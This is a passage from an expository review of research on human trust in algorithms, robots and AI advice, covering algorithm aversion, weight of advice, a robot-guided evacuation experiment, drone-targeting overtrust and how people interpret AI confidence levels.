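Dzindolet's students had little at stake and saw each slide only briefly, which may explain their behaviour. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found similar behaviour in a slower task, and their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion* gave it the name that most later researchers use. In five studies, people forecast either business students' performance from their applications or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information.

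The design distinguished a dislike of algorithms from a reaction to their performance. Participants saw forecasts and their outcomes from the model, a human, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. The human forecaster was the participant in most of the studies and another person in one. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business-school task, and 90% to 97% more in the airline task.

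People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human. They lost confidence faster in the model than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake.

The surprise calculation above only partly justifies this, because people who saw both sets of forecasts could compare them. An advantage of 15% to 29% is hard to see in a handful of noisy forecasts, since the human will be closer on many of them by luck. The difference is much easier to see when one error is nearly twice the other, as in the airline studies, so those studies are stronger evidence that people were making a mistake.

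In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let people adjust a model's forecasts. Participants forecast students' percentile scores on a mathematics test and learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, and by 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a further study, 71% of those who could adjust each forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust it.

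An adjustment of 2 percentiles does little to correct a forecast that misses by 17.5, so people can't have wanted it mainly to fix the model's errors. The researchers concluded that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much they have. Allowing the adjustment also does little harm to accuracy, because it can never worsen a forecast by more than 2 percentiles, and people who accepted the adjustable model made better forecasts than those who refused it.

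*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the design with 280 people and again found that they used a model more if they could adjust it. Showing some participants a visualization of the model's reasoning had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Dzindolet's students responded to a reason why their aid might fail, which is easier to understand than a picture of how a model weighs its inputs. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) found that remedies for algorithm aversion had an average effect of 0.23 across 32 experiments, which is small by the usual conventions.

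### Weight of advice

A choice between two forecasters forces people to take one and drop the other. Researchers who want to know how far advice moves someone use the weight of advice, which compares the change a person makes with the change that full acceptance would have required:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. They have moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had stayed at 100 and 1 if they had adopted 140. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. An average of 0.5 can also result when half the people in a group copy the advice and half ignore it.

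Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure and got results that seem to contradict Dietvorst's. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 after advice attributed to the algorithm and to about 154 after advice attributed to people.

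People again preferred algorithms when they forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome had expected the opposite.

How much weight people *should* give advice depends on how accurate it is compared with their own estimate. If the two have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, their weighted average has the smallest expected squared error when the advice gets a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* is that of the adviser's. If both are equally accurate, the weight should be 0.5. If the person is typically off by 20 and the adviser by 10, it should be 400/500, or 0.8.

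A weight of 0.45 is therefore too low even for an adviser who is only as good as the person being advised. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm to other people but may still have used it too little. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 paper on dishonesty, gives the usual definitions. Algorithm aversion is resistance to algorithms even when they demonstrably beat human judgement, and algorithm appreciation is a greater readiness to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. One person can show both in a single answer, by following an algorithm more than they would follow a person but less than its accuracy justifies.

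### Where the two results part

Definitions do not fully explain the opposing results, since Dietvorst's participants abandoned the model for a human while Logg's leaned towards the algorithm. The clearest difference between the studies is that Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail. Much like Dzindolet's students before the first slide, they had high expectations and no disappointments. Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model err either, were more willing to choose it than participants who had.

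*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* found a similar pattern over a longer period outside the laboratory. For 18 days, 401 people made financial predictions with advice from an algorithm or a human. When the advice was inaccurate, they used the algorithm's less than the human's. But seeing a machine err does not always make people rely on it less. In an emergency, they may follow a guide robot that has just failed in front of them.

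What people learn from experience also depends on how errors are distributed. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* found that experienced participants, when asked for advice, favoured the option that was better most of the time, even if it was worse on average. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 every time, and a human's by 5 on nine occasions and by 100 on the tenth. The human is closer nine times out of ten but has a larger average error, 14.5. A person who judges the two by how often each is closer will abandon the algorithm, even though it never made a serious mistake.

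People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they would use instead. Logg and colleagues offered some people a choice between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, and 88% chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. Overconfidence could explain this difference, whatever people think of machines. But overconfidence alone can't explain Dietvorst's findings, because people also avoided the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

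People who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They probably had more reason than most people to trust their own forecasts, but not on the questions in this experiment.

The studies also differ in whether people could combine the machine's answer with their own. Logg's participants could adjust their estimates a little or a lot, while Dietvorst's had to choose one forecaster for the whole series. The 2018 experiments connect the two designs, because most people returned to the model once they could make even tiny changes to its forecasts. Dzindolet's students also fit this pattern, since they took hints from a detector but would not let it decide for them.

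### Which tasks people leave to machines

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have examined how the kind of task affects people's attitudes to AI. Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Where both conditions held, the pooled effect was 0.27 in favour of AI. Where either was missing, it was 0.50 against AI. These effects are differences between averages, measured in standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 against AI means that a randomly chosen response to a human is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.27 in favour of AI, the response to the AI is more favourable about 58% of the time.

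MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) illustrates the idea by noting that people may prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for skin cancer, but readily turn to AI for stock trends. The account explains more than a division between objective and subjective tasks would. Romantic attraction is highly subjective, yet Logg's participants followed the algorithm when judging it, perhaps because they were predicting a stranger's taste and did not expect anything tailored to themselves.

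Stock trends are a less secure example. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI or both, and people preferred the human forecasts. People who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. The overall preference for human forecasts is compatible with Qin's account if most people did not believe AI was the better analyst. But unless researchers measure perceived capability beforehand, an account based on it can be made to fit almost any result.

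Other meta-analyses find that people modestly favour humans on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds an average effect of −0.21, meaning a human would win about 56% of random comparisons. It attributes part of consumers' resistance to the way researchers study it, and describes that resistance as changing fast. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), using 468 effects from 95 articles, also find that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average, which they attribute to prejudice. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, find that sceptical customers still value the performance of automated agents.

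An average over so many settings gives little guidance about any one of them. Much of this research also concerns how much customers like a service, which differs from how much weight they give a forecast. The effects of study method are more informative. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI when each participant met either a human or an AI than when the same participant met both, apparently because people who meet both notice what the machine lacks. Appreciation was also stronger in people's reports than in their behavior.

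The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis with a similar pattern, in which people strongly favoured human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they judged it as bystanders. This suggests that people would speak well of AI advice but hesitate to follow it, though several investment experiments have found nearly the reverse.

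### Preferring a person and following the machine

In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT with those of a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But most people picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations.

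People's preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when they saw how the investments performed along the way. Unlike the visible errors in Dietvorst's work, an early loss is poor evidence of bad advice, because a sound investment can lose money for a month and a foolish one can gain. The paper concludes that outcomes distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.

Choosing an adviser and following advice call for different judgements, though a meta-analysis may class both as behaviour. Someone choosing an adviser can judge only the source, while someone who has received advice can also judge whether it makes sense. Aydin and Malle, in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, proposed that people process source and content separately, and found in two surveys that an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's.

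Results differ between experiments. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people revised their judgements further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's, in both a health care and a finance scenario. The gap was wider in health care because people moved further towards the medical expert than towards the financial one, while moving about equally far towards the AI in both scenarios.

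People often can't recognise bad financial advice, which matters if the content of advice does much of the persuading. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reported a paid experiment in which people chose how much to invest and with which provider. One provider was cheaper at every level of contribution. Some participants received a recommendation from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human adviser, which the researchers had made either correct or biased. Correct AI advice improved decisions considerably, while biased AI advice strongly steered people towards worse ones.

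Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, at City, University of London, measured both whether people preferred an AI or a human adviser and how much advice influenced them. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, describes two experiments in which participants played an investment game for real money. One had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the other had 578 participants and 26 rounds. In each round, players decided how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final investment. They also rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference.

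The average preference in the first experiment was 56.78, a slight but statistically significant lean towards humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, and it did not differ between AI and human advisers. The second experiment repeated both results with a larger sample, which matters because a study of 138 people could easily miss a modest difference. Musso's 2024 conference abstract, which covers 716 participants (the sum of the two samples), also reports that people used AI and human advice to a similar degree.

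People with a strong preference for human or AI advisers gave more weight to advice from the kind they preferred. Because some preferred humans and others preferred AI, these effects could largely cancel out in the averages. People's stated intentions for using the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference did. Musso's explanation is that people compare two advisers when they state a preference, but not when they take advice. A player in this game had one adviser and one recommendation to consider. At the average weight, a player who first invested 100 and was advised to invest 140 would have ended at about 117, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

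## A guide robot in a simulated fire: following a machine that has already failed

People who abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err could use their own forecasts instead, and they were under no time pressure. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a harder situation, in which a robot guides someone badly and a few minutes later points the way out of a building that seems to be on fire. They expected people to ignore such a robot, but all 26 participants followed it, including the half who had seen it fail.

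### How the robot failed and who followed it

The participants, mostly students, expected to follow a robot to a meeting room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them they were also testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. The four-wheeled robot had a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms with lighted wands. A hidden researcher controlled it.

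The robot led 13 people along an efficient route and the other 13 along a roundabout one. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the roundabout route, on which the robot led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. This exit was new to them and had no exit sign, unlike the front door, where they had come in.

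All 13 people followed a robot that had guided them badly, which is striking, but the group was small. If 79% of all such people would follow the robot, everyone in a group of 13 would still do so about one time in twenty. The result also can't show that the bad guidance left trust intact. Suppose someone sees smoke along the front route and gives it a 60% chance of being safe. They would have given the robot's exit a 90% chance, but after watching the robot get lost, they give it 70%. They still follow the robot, so a count of followers misses their loss of trust.

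The researchers then looked for a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. They tested 16 more people in three variants, which Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, calls the broken robot, the immobilised robot and incorrect guidance. Five people were in the immobilised-robot variant and six in the incorrect-guidance variant, which leaves five for the broken robot. An experimenter told several participants that the robot had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance variant, the robot pointed to a dark room that had furniture in the way and no visible exit.

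In an interview for WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two stayed beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of the 16 people in the variants must have done so too. Even in the dark-room variant, most people did not leave the way they had come in, though people did begin to question the robot. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that they questioned it only when it made mistakes during the emergency.

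### Why people may have followed

Participants said afterwards that they trusted the robot. According to Wagner's slides, they had focused on it and few had noticed the exit sign, so most were probably not choosing the robot over a marked exit. But they could still have left through the door they came in by, as people in emergencies tend to do. They followed the robot instead, so it clearly had some influence.

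Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure whom people were more willing to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Faced with smoke and little time, people may have looked for an instruction and taken the robot's, without stopping to consider what its earlier detour implied. The experiment did not vary how much time people had, so it did not directly test this explanation.

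The robot's label may also have affected trust. In Lee and See's account, people can base trust on a machine's purpose as well as its performance, and this robot had a lit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot". Readers of Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) made the related point that leading people to a meeting room was not the robot's real job. On this view, participants had seen it fail at a side task but had no evidence about the task it was built for. Their trust would then have high functional specificity, meaning that they judged the robot's functions separately, which would also explain why mistakes during the evacuation raised doubts when earlier mistakes had not. However, the earlier failure was relevant to the evacuation, because finding a meeting room and finding an exit both require a robot to know where it is in a building.

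Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, suggest that people may assume a robot has knowledge. This assumption is hard to check in an unfamiliar building, and a robot that points firmly to an unknown exit could seem to have information about the fire the person lacks.

### Did they trust the robot or the experimenters?

Schneier's readers also objected that the robot represented the experimenters' authority. Participants had agreed to follow it in a university building as part of a study, so they had good reason to think that nobody would let it lead them into danger. The experimenter's announcement that the robot had broken down partly answers this objection, since an experimenter who says this is hardly vouching for the robot.

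I would expect the objection to matter less for predicting behaviour than for naming its cause.

An office building's managers would also have to install such a robot, and people there could trust it because they trusted the managers. The experiment may therefore show how people would behave without showing that they trusted the robot itself.

Experimenters played a smaller role in two later studies. Wagner describes a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues in which students, unaware that they were in an experiment, met a robot trying to enter a secure building. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part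 in a robot experiment. They ran 112 people in all, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms the high rate of following in a larger sample. The study mainly compared individuals with groups, and one kind of robot guidance with another, so it is weaker evidence about robots that have already failed.

### Did they believe in the fire?

If participants thought the smoke was a trick, they had little to lose by following the robot, and so lacked the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. Wagner's slides show low realism scores, which support this objection, but they also show a noticeable change in how confused people felt.

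These scores fit badly with one explanation the researchers have offered for their results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that real emergencies trigger a fight-or-flight response that changes how people decide, but only if they believe they may be in danger. People who found the fire unconvincing probably felt little of that response. Confusion is a more plausible explanation, because people can be unsure what is happening and what they are supposed to do without being afraid.

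Making the emergency more convincing is difficult. Wagner notes that participants could hurt themselves if they panicked, and that word of a fake fire spreads quickly around a university. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that the group has turned to virtual reality for these reasons.

### What changed in virtual evacuations

On ordinary computer screens, earlier failures do put people off. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide, and its performance affected their trust. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) went further by adding a crowd. A robot guided remote participants to a virtual meeting room, with or without mistakes, and an emergency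 followed. The robot then offered to guide them to an exit on the right, while some of them saw a crowd running to the left. It either led them all the way or directed them on to the next robot. Wagner's review gives the share who followed:

| What the participant had seen | Robot leads all the way | Robot directs to the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
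| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake, crowd going the other way | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led all the way and there was no crowd, its earlier mistake reduced the number of people who followed it by a fifth. With a crowd running the other way, the same mistake reduced the number by about three quarters. Participants therefore remembered the mistake, and it affected their choice much more when they had somebody else to follow. In the Georgia Tech building, each participant met the robot with no crowd present. These results are the best available evidence that people keep following a machine they have reason to doubt because they lack a good alternative.

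The way the robot gave directions can't explain the whole difference between the virtual and physical results. The Georgia Tech robot pointed the way, much like the robots that directed people onwards, yet everyone followed it after a mistake, compared with 19% in the virtual experiment. Being in the building may have made people more anxious, more confused or more eager to please the experimenters. Wagner calls the attempts to confirm the simulations with physical experiments "mixed".

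*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the danger of overtrust as one reason to build robots that keep out of evacuees' way and do not try to guide them. Robinette proposed that a robot should tell people when it has made a mistake. In virtual evacuations, the timing of such messages mattered, and apologies and promises worked when they came at the moment of the decision.

### Random advice about who is an enemy

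The evacuees seem to have set aside the evidence they had about their robot. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people almost no evidence. Their participants flew a simulated military drone to 12 places. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol that marked enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

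A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant. It had said that it could process such images but might make mistakes. It actually processed nothing, and it disagreed on half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant judged the photograph again, gave a new confidence rating and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

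| | Experiment 1: 135 students | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Judgements reversed after it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final judgements correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Confidence, if the robot agreed and they kept their answer | up 16 points | up 16 points |
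| Confidence, if it disagreed and they kept their answer | down 9 points | down 8 points |
| Confidence, if it disagreed and they reversed | unchanged | up 4 points |

Decisions to fire or withdraw changed about as often, in 61.9% and 66.7% of the cases where the robot disagreed. People were less willing to reverse themselves when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies.

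The accuracy loss of about 20 points applies only to trials on which the robot disagreed. Agreement changed almost no answers, so the loss over all 12 trials was roughly half that. The effect on confidence is in some ways more troubling, because the robot's random agreement made people considerably more confident in their answers even though it was no evidence that those answers were right.

Holbrook and colleagues remark that participants might have been expected to notice that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. But, like the people who judged coloured squares without feedback, they had little evidence except how often the machine agreed with them, and self-doubt would have made that hard to interpret. Someone who knew they were right 72% of the time would expect a perfect robot to agree on eight or nine of 12 trials and might wonder why it agreed on only six,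 while someone who thought they were right 55% of the time would expect six or seven and notice nothing odd. Average confidence in the first experiment was 55 out of 100, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". This is not a probability, but it suggests that many participants felt they were close to guessing.

For the same reason, "overtrust" describes the outcome better than it describes the participants' reasoning. The robot's advice was random, so they certainly trusted it too much. But the robot had told them that it could process the images, and in the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believed those ratings would have been right to defer to the robot when unsure.

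Holbrook and colleagues think people deferred to the robot at least partly because they thought it competent, and not only for social reasons, since those who rated it as more intelligent reversed their judgements more often. But these ratings were collected after the task, and people may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. The second experiment offers stronger evidence that the deference wasn't only social. People reversed 65.1% of their judgements when the robot that disagreed was a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box and never reacted to their choices, compared with 67.9% when it was a talking humanoid. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its projection on a screen.

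### Reliance that performance has not earned

Lee and Moray's rule predicts that people will rely on a machine more when they doubt themselves, even if their trust in it stays the same. Holbrook's results fit this. In the first experiment, people who reversed after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of 49, and those who kept their answer had started at 66. In the second, the averages were 50 and 67. A robot with no record could therefore change most judgements, because many people began with little confidence in their own.

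This does not show that doubt caused the reliance. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, and the people who felt least sure may have differed in other ways, such as how capable they thought the robot was. A direct test would vary how long people saw the photographs and keep the robot the same. The evacuation experiments have a similar gap, since nobody compared people who knew the building well with people who did not.

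Doubt also seems to lead people to rely on a machine only if they believe it can help. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, dealt with ethics, which people are less inclined to think a machine understands. Participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly. These are self-reports, and Wagner found that evacuees' accounts of their behaviour often conflict with the paths they took. But they suggest that people who are torn over a decision can still give a machine's advice little weight if they think the question is outside its competence.

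## A machine that says how sure it is

The robot that advised the drone pilots delivered every verdict in the same way, so the pilots couldn't tell from its advice which verdicts were good. Many machines include a confidence level with each answer, such as "90%" or "I'm fairly sure". A person could then decide case by case whether to follow the machine or overrule it.

Whether stating confidence helps people depends first on how informative the number is. A machine that gets 70 of 100 answers right and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. A machine that reports 99% for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a person who noticed the pattern could identify every error. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it with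 the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for the first machine, no better than a coin toss, and 1 for the second.

People can make up for a machine's poor calibration by interpreting its confidence numbers differently, for instance by treating 95% as a warning. This doesn't work for poor discrimination, because if right and wrong answers get the same numbers, people can't use the numbers to tell which answers are right.

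### Learning to reread the numbers

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it is right. On each of 50 trials, participants watched dots of two colours move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether it was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct and earned a cent if it was. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so its stated confidence was the only useful evidence.

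Each of the 200 participants worked with one of four AIs. The table shows each AI's typical confidence in right and wrong answers, before rounding, and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
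| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who read the numbers perfectly would have scored 97% with any of the four AIs. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. By the last ten trials, they had learned to allow for its overconfidence and did as well as people with the standard AI.

The low early score with the standard AI is more surprising, because anyone who accepted every answer above 50% and rejected the rest would have scored about 97% from the start. The scale may have confused people. With only two colours to choose from, an AI that gives its own answer a 30% chance should have picked the other colour. Some participants may have read 30% as weak support for the answer when it was a strong sign of an error.

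The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. In the reversed AI group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing at random would beat it about 13% of the time. But the reversed AI group averaged 69%, so if its non-learners were guessing, its learners must have averaged about 84%, which is nearly as good as the other groups. Probably few people in the group scored close to 69%.

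### How belief changes from trial to trial

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own belief that the AI is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Both sides are in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which sets how likely someone thinks an answer is to be right when the machine gives it with 50% confidence. The slope *w* is sensitivity, or how strongly belief rises with the stated confidence. Someone who takes the numbers at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. At the start, participants averaged a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they thought an answer given with 50% confidence was about 65% likely to be right.

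After each trial, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error. The model changes *b* by a learning rate times this error, and *w* by a learning rate times this error times the log-odds of *c*.

Suppose a person with the average starting values sees an answer stated at 90%. Their belief that it is right is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12, in log-odds, which is 89%. If the answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both parameters, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34, and the person would give the next answer stated at 90% only about a 76% chance of being right. The table shows how this one trial changes the person's belief at other stated confidences, and what would have happened if the answer had been right.

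| Next stated confidence | Belief before | Belief after a wrong 90% answer | Belief after a right 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 90% |

The error lowers belief in a 90% answer by 13 points, while a success raises it by only one. The model produces this lopsided reaction without assuming any special dislike of machine errors, because the person already expected a success at 90%. The first row shows that after a confident error, the person believes a 10% answer more than before, because they have learned that the numbers mean less in general.

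Ignoring the overconfident AI's numbers would have been a mistake, since they separated right answers from wrong ones very well and were simply too high. In the fitted model, people mostly avoided this mistake. After wrong answers, their learning rate was 0.46 for baseline trust and only 0.05 for sensitivity to the numbers, so a confident error made them more sceptical of every answer without making them ignore the numbers. Their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the session, so they went from giving an answer stated at 50% about a 65% chance of being right to giving it a 13% chance. With the underconfident AI, baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5.

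Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative errors. They may be reading too much into the learning rates. The model holds each person's rates constant over all 50 trials, but nobody could have known on the first trial which AI they had. The rates summarise how people ended up learning in each condition, and don't show that people chose a strategy to suit that condition. The model's predictions matched 75% of judgements, which is decent for a model with six fitted values per person.

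According to the model, both learners and non-learners in the reversed condition began by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to take higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. Non-learners ended with an average of 0.01, so they had stopped relying on the confidence numbers but had not learned that the relationship was reversed.

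### Why learning may be slower outside the laboratory

Participants in this experiment got feedback immediately after every judgement, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a contract clause may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right. The participants also had no usable evidence of their own. In most real decisions people know something about the question, which gives them another way to catch errors but also a reason to pay less attention to the machine's stated confidence.

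The AIs' confidence was also unusually informative. For each of the first three, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was above 99% before rounding. Real systems do far worse. For the language models discussed below, this chance, called the AUC, was about 0.75. If the AIs here had separated right answers from wrong ones only that well, even someone who interpreted their confidence perfectly would have scored about 68%. Learners would have had less to gain, and many individual outcomes would have misled them.

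Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the colour-judging experiments, in which trust failed to follow a machine's reliability even when people saw the right answer after every trial. Those machines gave no sign of which answers were doubtful, so people could learn only how often the machine was right overall, and that kept changing. Li and Steyvers's participants had such a sign on every trial, and it stayed informative throughout. They were also paid to judge whether the AI was correct, which probably held their attention better than moving a trust slider. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

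### Meeting a number for the first time

People usually see a stated confidence without 50 rounds of practice, and they disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about designs that showed a percentage under each answer. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. The meaning people assume can affect whether they check an answer, because someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked it has little reason to do so.

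Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong and, for most people, came with a sign of high or low confidence. High confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Being right raised it by about as much, and neither effect was large.

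The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. The confidence indicators could therefore change how much people trusted an answer, but could not help them trust the right ones. Participants did not have to act on the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance. Once participants learned whether an answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, while the type of indicator had no significant effect. On average, trust fell further after high confidence than after low, and Warren and colleagues report that it fell most after confident errors.

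They suggest that cautious signs of confidence may be safer for this reason. But a machine that understates its confidence also gives people a reason to reject good answers, and lowering every number doesn't improve discrimination. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for both understatement and overstatement, but they had feedback.

Words avoid the false precision of a percentage, but readers may misinterpret them. People attach widely varying numbers to the same phrase, according to the research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), although they agree fairly well on a few, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compared language models with a collection of human judgements and found that the models attached substantially different levels of certainty to such words, so a reader who understands "likely" as other people use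 it may still misread it from a model.

### What language models know and what their readers think they know

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Researchers can use these to estimate the probability the model gave its answer. The user normally sees only the text, which can sound equally certain whether that probability was 95% or 40%.

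*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Readers also thought the answers more accurate than they were. The size of this overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

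In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write with different levels of certainty. Readers gave the lowest estimates when an answer began "I am not sure", higher ones for "I am somewhat sure", and the highest for "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

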